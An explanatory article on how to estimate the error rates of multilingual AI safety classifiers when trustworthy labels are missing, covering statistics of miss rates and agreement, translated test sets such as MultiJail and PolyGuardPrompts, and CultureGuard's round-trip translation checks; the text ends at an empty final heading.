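# Validating safety classifiers in languages without trustworthy labels

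## What an error rate is, and why labels are missing in many languages

A safety classifier is a program that marks text as unsafe or safe under a written policy. Social media companies run classifiers on posts. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' prompts and the chatbot's responses, then block whatever is flagged or send it to a human reviewer. A classifier used with a chatbot is also called a guardrail or guard model. Every classifier makes mistakes, and developers normally find out how many by comparing its output with the judgements of people who know the language and the policy. In many languages other than English, those judgements don't exist or aren't trustworthy.

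OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two classifiers that anyone may download, describes an older and a newer way to build a safety classifier. In the older design, developers train a program on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text but never give it the policy itself. In the newer design, they give a language model the policy together with the message, so they can change the rules without retraining the model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reproduces a typical short instruction for such a model, which lists the forbidden categories, gives the conversation, and asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. One version of the instruction is for the user's last message and another is for the chatbot's last answer. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason step by step before they answer,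 describes a guard model that can judge the reasoning as well.

### Counting the errors

A gold label is a judgement on an item, made or checked by competent people, that is treated as the truth when counting errors. Suppose 100,000 messages have gold labels, and 1,000 of them are unsafe. A classifier flags 1,500 messages, 700 of them correctly. Each message then falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
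|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Passed as safe | 300 | 98,200 | 98,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The prevalence, the share of all messages that are truly unsafe, is 1%. The classifier passed 300 of the 1,000 unsafe messages, so its miss rate (or false negative rate) is 30%. It flagged 800 of the 99,000 safe messages, so its false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is 0.8%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages the classifier caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate, or 70%. Precision is the share of flags that were right, 700 out of 1,500, or 47%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.56 here.

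Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 98.9%, even though the classifier misses 30% of unsafe messages. A program that flagged nothing would score slightly higher, at 99.0%. The classifier's false alarm rate is only 0.8%, but safe messages outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so it flags more safe messages than unsafe ones.

F1 also depends on prevalence. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, is run on a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe messages, it raises about 8 false alarms instead of 800. Precision rises to 99% and F1 to 0.82. Academic test sets are often roughly balanced like this, unlike live traffic. An F1 of 0.82 in one language and 0.56 in another may therefore reflect only the make-up of the two test sets, which is a good reason to ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

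### Small samples and disagreeing annotators

Nobody checks 100,000 messages by hand in a language with few annotators. Suppose instead that native speakers have identified 50 unsafe messages at random, and that the classifier passed 15 of them. The miss rate in the sample is 30%, but another 50 messages might have given 24% or 38%. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range from a procedure that would, over many repeated samples, capture the true rate 95% of the time. The simplest version for a proportion p in a sample of n items is

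p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here runs from 17% to 43%.

That formula breaks down when samples are small or errors rare. Had the classifier missed none of the 50, the interval would shrink to exactly zero, as if the sample had proved the classifier perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem on simulated tests whose true success rates they knew (the CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the simple formula rests). With 100 items per test, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson devised in 1927. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives Wilson's formula, which with z = 1.96 is

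(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a classifier misses 15 of 50 unsafe messages, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate is 19% to 44%. If it misses none of the 50, the interval is 0% to 7%. When 1% of messages are unsafe, speakers would have to read about 5,000 random messages to find 50 unsafe ones, so audits often end with wide intervals.

An interval of this kind covers the luck of the draw and nothing else. If the labels are wrong, it is a precise statement about the wrong quantity. The usual check on labels is to have two people judge the same items independently and see how often they agree, but raw agreement flatters them, since two people who guessed would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

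κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. The obstetricians agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so by chance they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

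Correcting for chance agreement matters most when harmful messages are rare, as they usually are. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of the same 1,000 messages as unsafe, with only 2 in common. They agree on 98.4% of the messages because nearly all are plainly harmless. Chance alone would produce 98.0% agreement, so kappa is only 0.19. Researchers often label kappa values "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) or "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80), but these cut-offs are arbitrary, as noted in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses them.

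A high kappa does not show that labels are correct, whatever cut-off is used, because two annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree with each other. A classifier can likewise agree with labels that are wrong. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that F1 has the same formula as an old measure of how far two observers agree on positive cases. It is useful to read F1 this way, as a measure of how far a classifier agrees with whoever made the labels. It measures the classifier's errors only to the extent that those people were right.

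### How labels come to be missing

Testing in other languages is thin even for well-resourced products. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report OpenAI published with the two classifiers above, reports results by language only for a general-knowledge exam translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that the exam does not directly assess classification under a policy, so the report contains no miss rate for either language.

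According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages. Even widely used non-English languages received very little attention.

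*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the tests, reviewing 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026. It separates three conditions that people tend to group together under the phrase "low-resource language". Data scarcity is a shortage of digital text to train on, evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests designed for the language, and institutional scarcity is a lack of research groups, annotators and community representation to build those tests. Data scarcity has little to do with the number of speakers. Bengali, for example, has about 230 million native speakers and commonly counts as low-resource. The three conditions don't always occur together, since a language with modest training data can still have good tests if an institution has paid for them.

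Evaluation scarcity is the kind of scarcity that directly limits how well an error rate can be measured, and the review quantifies it. Of the 37 benchmarks, 27 test safety and 10 test general abilities such as reasoning. Nine of the 10 ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks. So native data can be collected in these languages, but safety researchers have done so less. Native speakers wrote all the text in 8 of the 37 benchmarks. Two consist wholly of translations from English, two are wholly synthetic, and the remaining 25 mix these sources.

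The review's figures also depend on human labels, and Mustafa and Wu reported how reliable those labels were, which many benchmark authors do not. Mustafa scored every benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions. Wu then rescored 12 of them without seeing the first scores, working from prepared summaries of the papers. Across 98 pairs of scores, they agreed exactly in 51% of cases and came within one point in 92%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.43 overall, 0.71 for whether a benchmark's categories of harm are local, and only 0.21 for whether its data are native. They returned to the papers to settle the disagreements, sharpened the weakest definitions and applied the revised definitions to all 37 benchmarks, but did not have a second person score the full set. The split between native, translated and mixed data is therefore best read as approximate.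 Their collection also leans towards English-language venues and may have missed work in regional journals.

Good labels are scarce partly because producing them takes money and people. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items of hateful and ordinary speech in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions. RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, paid professionals between 19 and 54 dollars an hour to adapt its text. Even a large project can yield few hateful examples. In some of AfriHate's languages the hate speech class has fewer than 200 items, and with 200 unsafe items a measured miss rate of 30% has a 95% interval from 24% to 37%. The available annotators may also come mostly from one country. AraSafe gathered 12,000 prompts from 110 native speakers of Arabic in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors were Egyptian.

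That skew matters because an Arabic speaker cannot competently judge text in every dialect. Moroccan and Egyptian speakers may understand each other poorly, yet projects often assign text to annotators without regard to dialect. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Inter-annotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg and colleagues (2024) tested whether annotators agreed less as sentences moved further from the standard language. They used 15 public datasets that kept each annotator's individual judgements, and found strong evidence of this pattern in 11. Datasets that publish only the majority label hide such disagreement. The researchers recommend sending strongly dialectal sentences to native speakers of that dialect.

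Labels in small languages are not always bad, though. Mustafa and Wu describe the HASOC competitions on hate speech detection, in which the best system reached an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English. Of the four languages compared, Bodo had the fewest resources but the most consistent annotators, with a kappa of 0.63 against 0.37 for English. Its items were also easier. Because of these differences, the higher F1 does not show that the systems work better in Bodo.

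Where annotators are lacking, developers commonly translate English items and keep the English labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for 46 languages, translated only the records whose labels had the cleanest origin, and kept those labels instead of deriving new ones in each language. This saves money and keeps the tests comparable, but the label was a judgement about the original text and may be false if the translation changes the meaning. LinguaSafe, another benchmark in the review, found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations before correction. The right answer can also change when the translation is accurate. SafetyBench dropped a whole category of sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers to political questions diverged systematically. Translation also narrows the range of language tested. HaloGuard's instructions require Hindi in Devanagari script and rule out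 the mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters that many people type, so a miss rate from such data doesn't cover those messages.

The last source of error is the policy itself, since a gold label is correct only relative to the rules the annotator applied. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian and related local languages, includes seven categories specific to Indonesia, among them regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy. Mustafa and Wu note that two widely used lists of harms contain none of the seven. Annotators who follow such a list will mark messages in these categories as safe, and if the classifier also passes them, they will be counted as correct verdicts. Adding more annotators would not expose the error, and higher agreement among them would make it harder to notice.

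False alarms get less attention than misses. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do not assess false alarms, and Mustafa and Wu count only five that measure them systematically. One of the five, CSRT, tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filter would have scored well on a test made up only of harmful prompts, but it blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali.

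### What unlabelled text can and cannot reveal

A fairly small number of gold labels would settle most of this. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, restates the classical result that a fresh random sample is enough to estimate any classifier's error rate on any kind of text, provided the classifier has not trained on that sample. The sample size depends on the margin of error and the confidence level. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

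Unlabeled text in the target language is of limited help in estimating error rates. Suppose the classifier from the table is moved from English to a second language and flags 3,000 of 100,000 messages instead of 1,500. The classifier may work as well as before, with more harm in the second language. The old miss rate and false alarm rate then carry over, and the 3,000 flags imply about 3,170 unsafe messages, 950 of which got through. Alternatively, the share of unsafe messages may be the same as in English, at 47% of flagged messages and 0.3% of passed ones. That gives about 1,700 unsafe messages, of which 295 got through, and a miss rate of 17% instead of 30%. The flag count is consistent with both explanations, and with a third in which the classifier reacts to unfamiliar spelling and nearly all 3,000 flags are wrong.

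Collecting more unlabelled messages would not let us decide between the two analysts. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that even complete knowledge of the labelled data in one setting and the unlabelled data in another does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the second. That requires a further assumption that fixes how likely each text in the second setting is to belong to each class. The two analysts' assumptions are simple versions of label shift and covariate shift, and Garg and colleagues show that no single estimation method can be right under both.

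Any error rate for a language without gold labels is an inference that depends on an assumption the unlabelled text cannot confirm. One method assumes that a translated prompt keeps the label of its English original. Another assumes that several classifiers do not make the same mistakes, and a third assumes that a classifier will perform in the language much as it does in languages with labels. Each assumption can fail while the others hold, so the methods can miss different errors.

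## MultiJail: native speakers check a translated test set

Label transfer, which means keeping English labels on translated items, assumes that if an English prompt is unsafe, its translation is unsafe too. That holds only if the English label was right, the translation kept whatever made the prompt harmful, and the same policy judgment applies for readers in the other society. MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, is a good test of the assumption because native speakers translated it and other native speakers later checked a third of the translations.

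### How wrong labels change a miss rate

Suppose 1,000 translated prompts all carry the label "unsafe", but 40 of them (4%) lost their harm in translation. A classifier misses 5% of the 960 prompts that are still unsafe, which is 48. It also passes 90% of the 40 harmless ones, or 36, and is right to do so. The test counts all 84 passes as misses, giving a miss rate of 8.4% instead of 5%. In general, if e is the share of items that have lost their harm, m the true miss rate and p the share of the harmless items that the classifier passes, then

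measured miss rate = (1 − e) × m + e × p.

A classifier that made no mistakes would still have a measured miss rate of 4% on this test because some labels are wrong. The better the classifier, the larger the share of its measured miss rate that comes from bad labels.

Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison. A second classifier that reacts mostly to alarming words might miss 7% of the unsafe prompts and pass only 10% of the harmless ones, since the alarming words are often still there. Its measured miss rate would be 7.1%, so it would appear to beat the first classifier although it makes more errors of both kinds.

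A translation can fail without making the label any less accurate. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used language models to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages and found that 1.2% of the supposedly translated items were still in English. A classifier's verdicts on those items measure its performance in English, whatever the target language.

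### The 315 prompts

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MultiJail, a test set for measuring how often chatbots give unsafe answers outside English. The test set combines 15 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with the first sentence of each of 300 red-teaming conversations (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) from a dataset Anthropic had published.

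Native speakers then translated all 315 prompts into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, with instructions to preserve the meaning. With the English originals, the set has 3,150 items. A separate group of native speakers checked a random subset of the translations, and the researchers aimed for a pass rate above 97%. This is careful work by the field's standards, since many multilingual test sets rely on machine translation.

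MultiJail has no items labelled safe, so it cannot measure a false alarm rate. It can measure a miss rate if its prompts really are unsafe, and *BabelSafe* (2026), a more recent multilingual benchmark, still describes all 315 that way. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), who introduced a safety classifier for 17 languages in *PolyGuard*, did not accept the label. They observed that a few of the prompts are innocuous in themselves but could lead a chatbot to produce something harmful, which makes them suitable for testing chatbots but not classifiers. They therefore had GPT-4o relabel the prompts, once with the instructions written for the classifier Llama Guard 3 and once with those for another, Aegis. The F1 scores of the classifiers they compared differed by less than one point between the two sets of labels. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of instructions, but GPT-4o produced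 both sets and may have made the same mistakes in each.

### What the native speakers found

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Stanford University, 2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail. The raters scored faithfulness to the English from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent), ignoring how harmful the content was. They rated 40 translations (4.2%) poor or unintelligible and found notable faults in another 66, for a total of 11%. These shares have no sampling error because the raters covered every item in their languages. But each language had only one rater, and a second might have rated some translations differently.

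Some of the worst translations were clearly no longer harmful. In one Bengali item, illegal drugs became medicine. In another, a slang term for starting a car without its key became a verb for warming it. In a Chinese item, drugging someone's drink became secretly drinking it. A classifier is right to pass any of these, but under label transfer each pass counts as a miss.

But a poorly rated translation can still have the right label. One Bengali translation turned a question about a nuclear attack on a country into one about letting that country build nuclear weapons, and the new question may well break the same policy. Some better-rated translations probably have wrong labels, because the instructions allowed a 3 for an otherwise sound translation that dropped the harmful part of a request. The share of changed labels could therefore be below 4% or well above it. If all 106 faulty translations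 were no longer harmful, the classifier in the example above would have a measured miss rate of 14.5%.

The English prompts have problems too. The native speakers noticed a prompt that asks how to stop criminals from misusing one's own credit card, which is hardly an unsafe request. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate all 315 English prompts on their wording alone, and it put 45 (14%) in the two most harmless categories. This estimate deserves less weight than the speakers' ratings because it came from a model, but it agrees in direction with what Kumar and colleagues had observed. Keeping only the first sentence of each conversation may have contributed, since someone trying to provoke a chatbot can begin with something innocent.

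If 14% of the English labels are wrong and a classifier passes 90% of those prompts, a true miss rate of 5% will be measured as about 17% in every language, including English. Comparisons between languages are less distorted than the rates themselves, because the same mislabeled prompts inflate the rate in each language.

### Finding suspect items from refusals

Most teams cannot find a native speaker to read every item. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that flags odd items without gold labels in the target language. It comes from item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. Suppose pupils take the same exam in English or Thai, and Thai pupils who match the English pupils on every other question keep failing question 12. Examiners can then suspect a problem with the Thai wording of that question without reading Thai.

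Here chatbots take the place of pupils, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The researchers tested 16 chat models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at four randomness settings, making 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the grades and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether the response was safe in 93% and 97% of cases. Native speakers helped them with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and they read machine translations of the responses in the other languages.

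The model gives the probability that a particular chatbot responds safely to a particular prompt in a particular language:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ, model ability: how reliably this chatbot responds safely in general. A correction δ allows it to be stronger or weaker in this language.
- β, prompt difficulty: how hard it is to respond safely to this prompt in English.
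- γ, language difficulty: a shift that applies to every prompt in this language.
- τ, the prompt-by-language gap: whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language after the other terms have done their work.
- α, discrimination: how sharply this prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

In English, γ, τ and δ are zero by definition, so gaps are always relative to English. Suppose a chatbot has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = −1, with α = 1 and δ = 0. The chatbot responds safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. A language difficulty of 0.3 lowers this to 85%. If the prompt also has a gap of 2, the probability falls to 43%. When many chatbots become this much less safe on one translated prompt but not on the others, the fit assigns the prompt a large τ, and a person should check the translation. Gaps can also be negative, and 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe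 in English.

#### Why the model needs anchors

The researchers cannot separate γ from τ using the responses alone. If every Swahili prompt is half a point harder than its English original, a language difficulty of 0.5 with no gaps fits the data exactly as well as a language difficulty of 0 with a gap of 0.5 on every prompt. To separate the two, the researchers need anchor items, which are prompts whose difficulty they assume differs across languages only by the general shift.

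The researchers chose 40 prompts as anchors. They first dropped prompts for which nearly all or nearly none of the responses were safe, since these provide little information. They then tested how differently each remaining prompt behaved in English and in each other language, and kept the 40 with the smallest average difference. The model holds the gaps between languages very close to zero for these anchors. For the other 275 prompts, its prior puts most gaps near zero but allows a few to be large.

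This procedure is somewhat circular, because it uses the same responses to select the anchors and then to measure the gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated data with planted gaps. When half of the prompts had gaps, and half of those gaps made the prompt harder while the rest made it easier, only 4% of the selected anchors were faulty. When every planted gap made its prompt harder, 60% were faulty, which is worse than picking at random. In a third simulation, with gaps that resembled those in the real data, 27% were faulty.

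One-sided errors are the worrying case for translation. If a translator softens most of the prompts, those prompts all shift in the same direction, and the shift would appear in the model as language difficulty. The method therefore has little chance of detecting a set that is bad throughout, though it can find occasional bad items in a mostly sound one.

#### How well the gaps point to mistranslations

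Among the 50 rated pairs with the most extreme gaps, six were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. The six come from four English prompts, and four of the six are in Bengali. A reviewer who started with the most anomalous items would find bad translations about three times as fast as one who read at random. But 34 of the 40 pairs with poor ratings lay outside the top 50, so a small gap does not show that a translation is good. The gaps also cannot identify the apparently benign English prompts, because a prompt that is harmless in every language behaves much the same in every language, and β captures its unusual behavior.

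Large gaps also have other causes. The prompt about starting a car has some of the largest gaps in the set in seven languages, including Thai, whose version is not among the six severe mistranslations. Perhaps the English slang is unusually easy to recognise as a request for help with theft, in which case English is the outlier. The choice of reference language affects the ranking. When the researchers refitted the model with each of the other languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared on average 38% of their combined entries, far more than expected by chance.

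Grading errors probably contribute too. Three machine judges disagreed about the safety of 18% of responses to the 100 most anomalous items, compared with 10% of responses to the other items.

#### Why translation quality explains 1% of the gaps and some of the worst ones

Across all items, translation quality is almost unrelated to the gaps. Automatic quality scores correlate with τ at about −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and the native speakers' ratings correlate at only −0.01. But the Bengali item about warming a car has a gap of 8.2, compared with an average of 0.125 for well-translated items.

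Both findings can be true because about nine in ten translations are good. Quality hardly varies among those, so it cannot explain why their gaps differ. The poor translations have larger gaps, averaging 0.58, but there are few of them. If the variance of the gaps is about 1, a difference of 0.46 between 4% of the items and the rest accounts for 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.46², or 0.8%, of that variance, so the correlation should be tiny.

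The 1% is not evidence that the labels are sound, because a miss rate counts every wrong label, even on items that contribute little to a correlation. Having 4% of labels wrong was enough to raise the miss rate from 5% to 8.4%.

#### Accurate translations that still behave oddly

Native speakers also looked at 30 pairs with a perfect translation rating but an extreme gap. They saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some prompts referred to things with no close local equivalent, such as US social security numbers or the FBI. In five of the 12, the speakers also felt that the tone of the request had changed, for instance by becoming less threatening than in English.

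A request for a named American's social security number is as unsafe in Bengali as in English, so the label transfers, even if few Bengali speakers would ever type it. A request that no longer sounds threatening in translation may deserve a different label. Zhang and colleagues claim only that culture is a plausible contributor to the outliers, and that caution seems right. The speakers annotated only items with extreme gaps, so we can't tell whether 12 in 30 is higher than the rate among ordinary items.

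#### From refusals to classifiers

All of these gaps describe how chatbots respond, so they don't show how well classifiers perform. A chatbot can respond safely to a dangerous question by answering in harmless generalities, but a classifier has to flag the question itself, and a prompt that chatbots handle badly in Thai may give a classifier no trouble. The speakers' ratings of the translations apply equally to classifiers, because a faulty translation is faulty for any system tested on it.

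The method could be applied to classifiers by running them on the same prompts and fitting the model to their flags. It would need a fair number of classifiers that differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues had 16 base models, enough to predict responses even in a language left out of the fit. With three or four similar classifiers, a bad translation would be hard to distinguish from a weakness they all share.

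### The check behind PolyGuardPrompts

PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that Kumar and colleagues published with their classifier, covers more languages than MultiJail and includes safe items, so it can be used to measure both error rates. GPT-4o translated the test portion of WildGuardMix, an English dataset of prompts and chatbot responses, into 16 languages by drafting each translation, listing its likely errors, and revising it. The set has about 29,000 items, including the English originals, and each translation keeps the label of its original.

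For the human check, Kumar and colleagues drew 50 items per language and recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. For each item, three annotators who knew both English and the target language scored the translation from 0 to 100 and marked both the English text and the translation as harmful or safe. The average score was 81, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi.

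The labels are more informative than the scores. Agreement between the majority label for the English text and the majority label for its translation averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two annotators. Only Japanese fell below 0.9, at 0.76. Alpha among individual annotators was just 0.46, so people often disagreed about what counts as harmful, but translation seldom changed the majority's view.

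This is decent evidence that the translations keep their harm, with some limits. The same people judged both versions of an item, which probably raised the agreement. They could also judge both versions safe when both are labeled unsafe in the test set, and this would not lower the 0.94. The 50 items per language were balanced between the test set and the classifier's training data, which other systems had translated, so only about 25 per language were test items. If 4% of the translations had lost their harm, a random sample of 25 would include none of them 36% of the time.

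| Check | Items people read | Annotators per item | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, by Deng and colleagues | Random subset in nine languages | Separate group of native speakers | Translation quality |
| MultiJail, by Zhang and colleagues | All 315 in each of three languages | One | Translation quality |
| PolyGuardPrompts, by Kumar and colleagues | 50 in each of 16 languages, about half from the test set | Three | Translation quality, and harm in both versions |

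Two studies from outside safety suggest how to improve these checks. For *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, bilingual annotators relabelled samples in both languages. Their labels matched the originals for 71% of the English items and 63% of the Myanmar ones. Comparing the two shows that translation can account for only about 8 of the 37 points of disagreement on the Myanmar items. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests, a native speaker relabelled 100 machine-translated items and disagreed with the label carried over from English on 11. A second speaker traced six of these disagreements to the first speaker's mistakes, three to wrong English labels and only two to the translation.

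Replacing the annotators with a language model makes the problem worse. Al Sahili and colleagues had one judge 1,213 safety prompts in English and in 11 translations, without showing it the versions side by side. Of the prompts it judged harmful in English, it judged 6.7% benign after translation. But its judgments differed from the original labels on 11% of the English prompts, so much of the 6.7% may come from its own inconsistency. When the researchers showed the same model each translation next to its source, it judged the intent or the mathematical content preserved in 99.6% of cases, but they consider that judgment too lenient to trust.

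Developers publish miss rates by language on PolyGuardPrompts, and the human check helps interpret them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports that its classifier for chatbot responses misses 4.6% of unsafe responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. In principle, such a difference could arise because some responses stopped being harmful when they were translated. If the true Hindi miss rate were also 4.6%, and the classifier passed 90% of the responses that had become harmless, about 21% of the Hindi responses labeled unsafe would have to be harmless to produce the reported rate.

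That is hard to reconcile with the annotators' results. For Hindi, alpha between the English and translated labels was 0.96, which on 50 evenly split items means about one changed label. The 95% Wilson interval for one in 50 has an upper limit of about 10%, and if 10% of the labels were wrong, the true Hindi miss rate would still be near 15%, three times the English rate. The false alarm rate is also higher in Hindi, at 12.8% against 4.7% in English. The classifier is almost certainly worse in Hindi on this kind of text, even if the measured miss rate of 22.2% is too precise. Both miss rates may also be too low for new text, because Lenin and colleagues generated some of the classifier's training data from its earlier failures on this test set.

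## CultureGuard: checking labels by translating there and back

Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original, so nobody has to read the target language. If an English prompt contains a question about how to poison a neighbour, and the question is still there after translation into Thai and back, the Thai version probably contains it too. NVIDIA's CultureGuard pipeline uses this method to check several hundred thousand safety labels.

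### An old check and an early warning

Back-translation comes from survey research. A psychologist comparing two countries needs the questions to mean the same thing in both languages, but may speak only one of them. Usually, one person translates the text, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the result with the original. A match suggests that the translation is sound. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970), 94 bilinguals from the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translated or back-translated six essays.

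Brislin said "suggests" because a bad translation can also produce a match. The two translators may share a habit, such as always pairing "amigo" with "friend" although the words are not quite equivalent. The second translator may guess what a poor translation was supposed to mean. Or the first translator may have kept the English grammar, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.

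Machine translation has the same problem. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put the idiom "tit for tat" through a free translation website. It became "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, but came back as a perfect "tit for tat". A sentence about a home page became acceptable Italian but came back as garbled English.

Such accidents might average out over a longer text, so Somers had five free systems translate four texts of about 100 sentences each, there and back. Outward and round-trip scores were unrelated (a correlation of −0.04) on BLEU, a metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference text. On another measure of word overlap, the correlation was 0.61, which he still considered too weak to be useful. Round trips often scored better than the outward translations, especially when the outward translation was poor. A system that could not analyse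 a sentence translated it word by word, and doing the same in reverse recovered the original words.

Somers cautioned that matching words raise both metrics' scores even in nonsense, so human ratings might have given a different result. But van Zaanen and Zwarts, in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, combined several systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors, and still found that round trips could not measure translation quality. Translation has improved greatly since then, but modern language models are also much better at guessing what a garbled sentence was supposed to mean, which may make bad translations harder to catch with a round trip.

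### How CultureGuard builds its dataset

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, started with an English dataset of labelled prompts and chatbot responses and converted it into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. With the English items, the result has 386,661 samples. The pipeline needs no human annotators and works in five steps:

1. A language model separates text tied to a particular culture from text that applies anywhere. A request for a joke about Jews counts as cultural, and a question about how to rob a house as generic. GPT-4o agreed with the sorting in 95% of cases.
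2. Another model, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrites the cultural items for the new setting while they are still in English. It changes names, food, festivals and the like, so for India the joke about Jews becomes a joke about Sardars (Sikhs). A jury of four models then labels each rewritten item, which stays only if the majority label matches the original one.
3. Google Translate puts the English text into the target language.
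4. The pipeline translates the text back into English. An English safety classifier labels the English text from before the trip and the one that came back, and the item stays only if the two labels match.
5. A language model rates each translation for fluency, accuracy and three other qualities. The threshold is deliberately low, at 3.5 out of 5, so that few items drop out here.

Step 4 compares labels, whereas the older method compares wording. Joshi and colleagues reason that a small change in meaning does little damage to a training set, but a changed label does a lot. Comparing labels suits label transfer well. Comparing wording would reject a bad translation such as MultiJail's Bengali question about nuclear weapons, while comparing labels could keep it.

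The researchers acknowledge several limits. Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or made only superficial changes, and GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Because the adaptation happens in English and uses a fixed list of harms, the pipeline can miss linguistic nuances and harms specific to one culture. It also discards an item when the back-translation contains an error, even if the first translation was good.

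### What each stage added

Joshi and colleagues trained the same language model on four versions of the data and tested the resulting classifiers on six datasets. Two of the datasets have separate scores for prompts and responses, so each classifier's average covers eight F1 scores, reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Average of eight scores | CultureGuard's own test, prompts | CultureGuard's own test, responses |
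|---|---|---|---|
| Translation without adaptation | 81.69 | 84.84 | 85.46 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.78 | 85.58 | 85.56 |
| With added jailbreak data | 83.12 | 85.43 | 84.57 |
| With quality filtering | 84.17 | 85.15 | 85.48 |

The researchers also translated the jailbreak data, which consist of 10,000 English prompts written to get around safeguards and the responses to them. For comparison, the English classifier used in step 4 averages 64.22 on the same tests, so training on several languages matters far more than any single stage.

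Quality filtering raised the average score by about one point, and half of that came from one test, XSafety. Scores on MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming also rose by more than a point each. MultiJail contains no items labelled safe outside English, and XSafety and Aya Red-teaming apparently don't either, since their published F1 and recall figures are consistent only with a precision of 100%. A classifier that flags more text always does better on such a test. PolyGuardPrompts includes safe items, and the classifier trained on filtered data scored slightly lower on both its prompts and its responses. The filter may therefore have produced cleaner labels, or just a classifier that flags more readily. It is also somewhat unclear what the last row compares, because the researchers describe even the first version of the data as filtered.

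### Four ways a round trip can end

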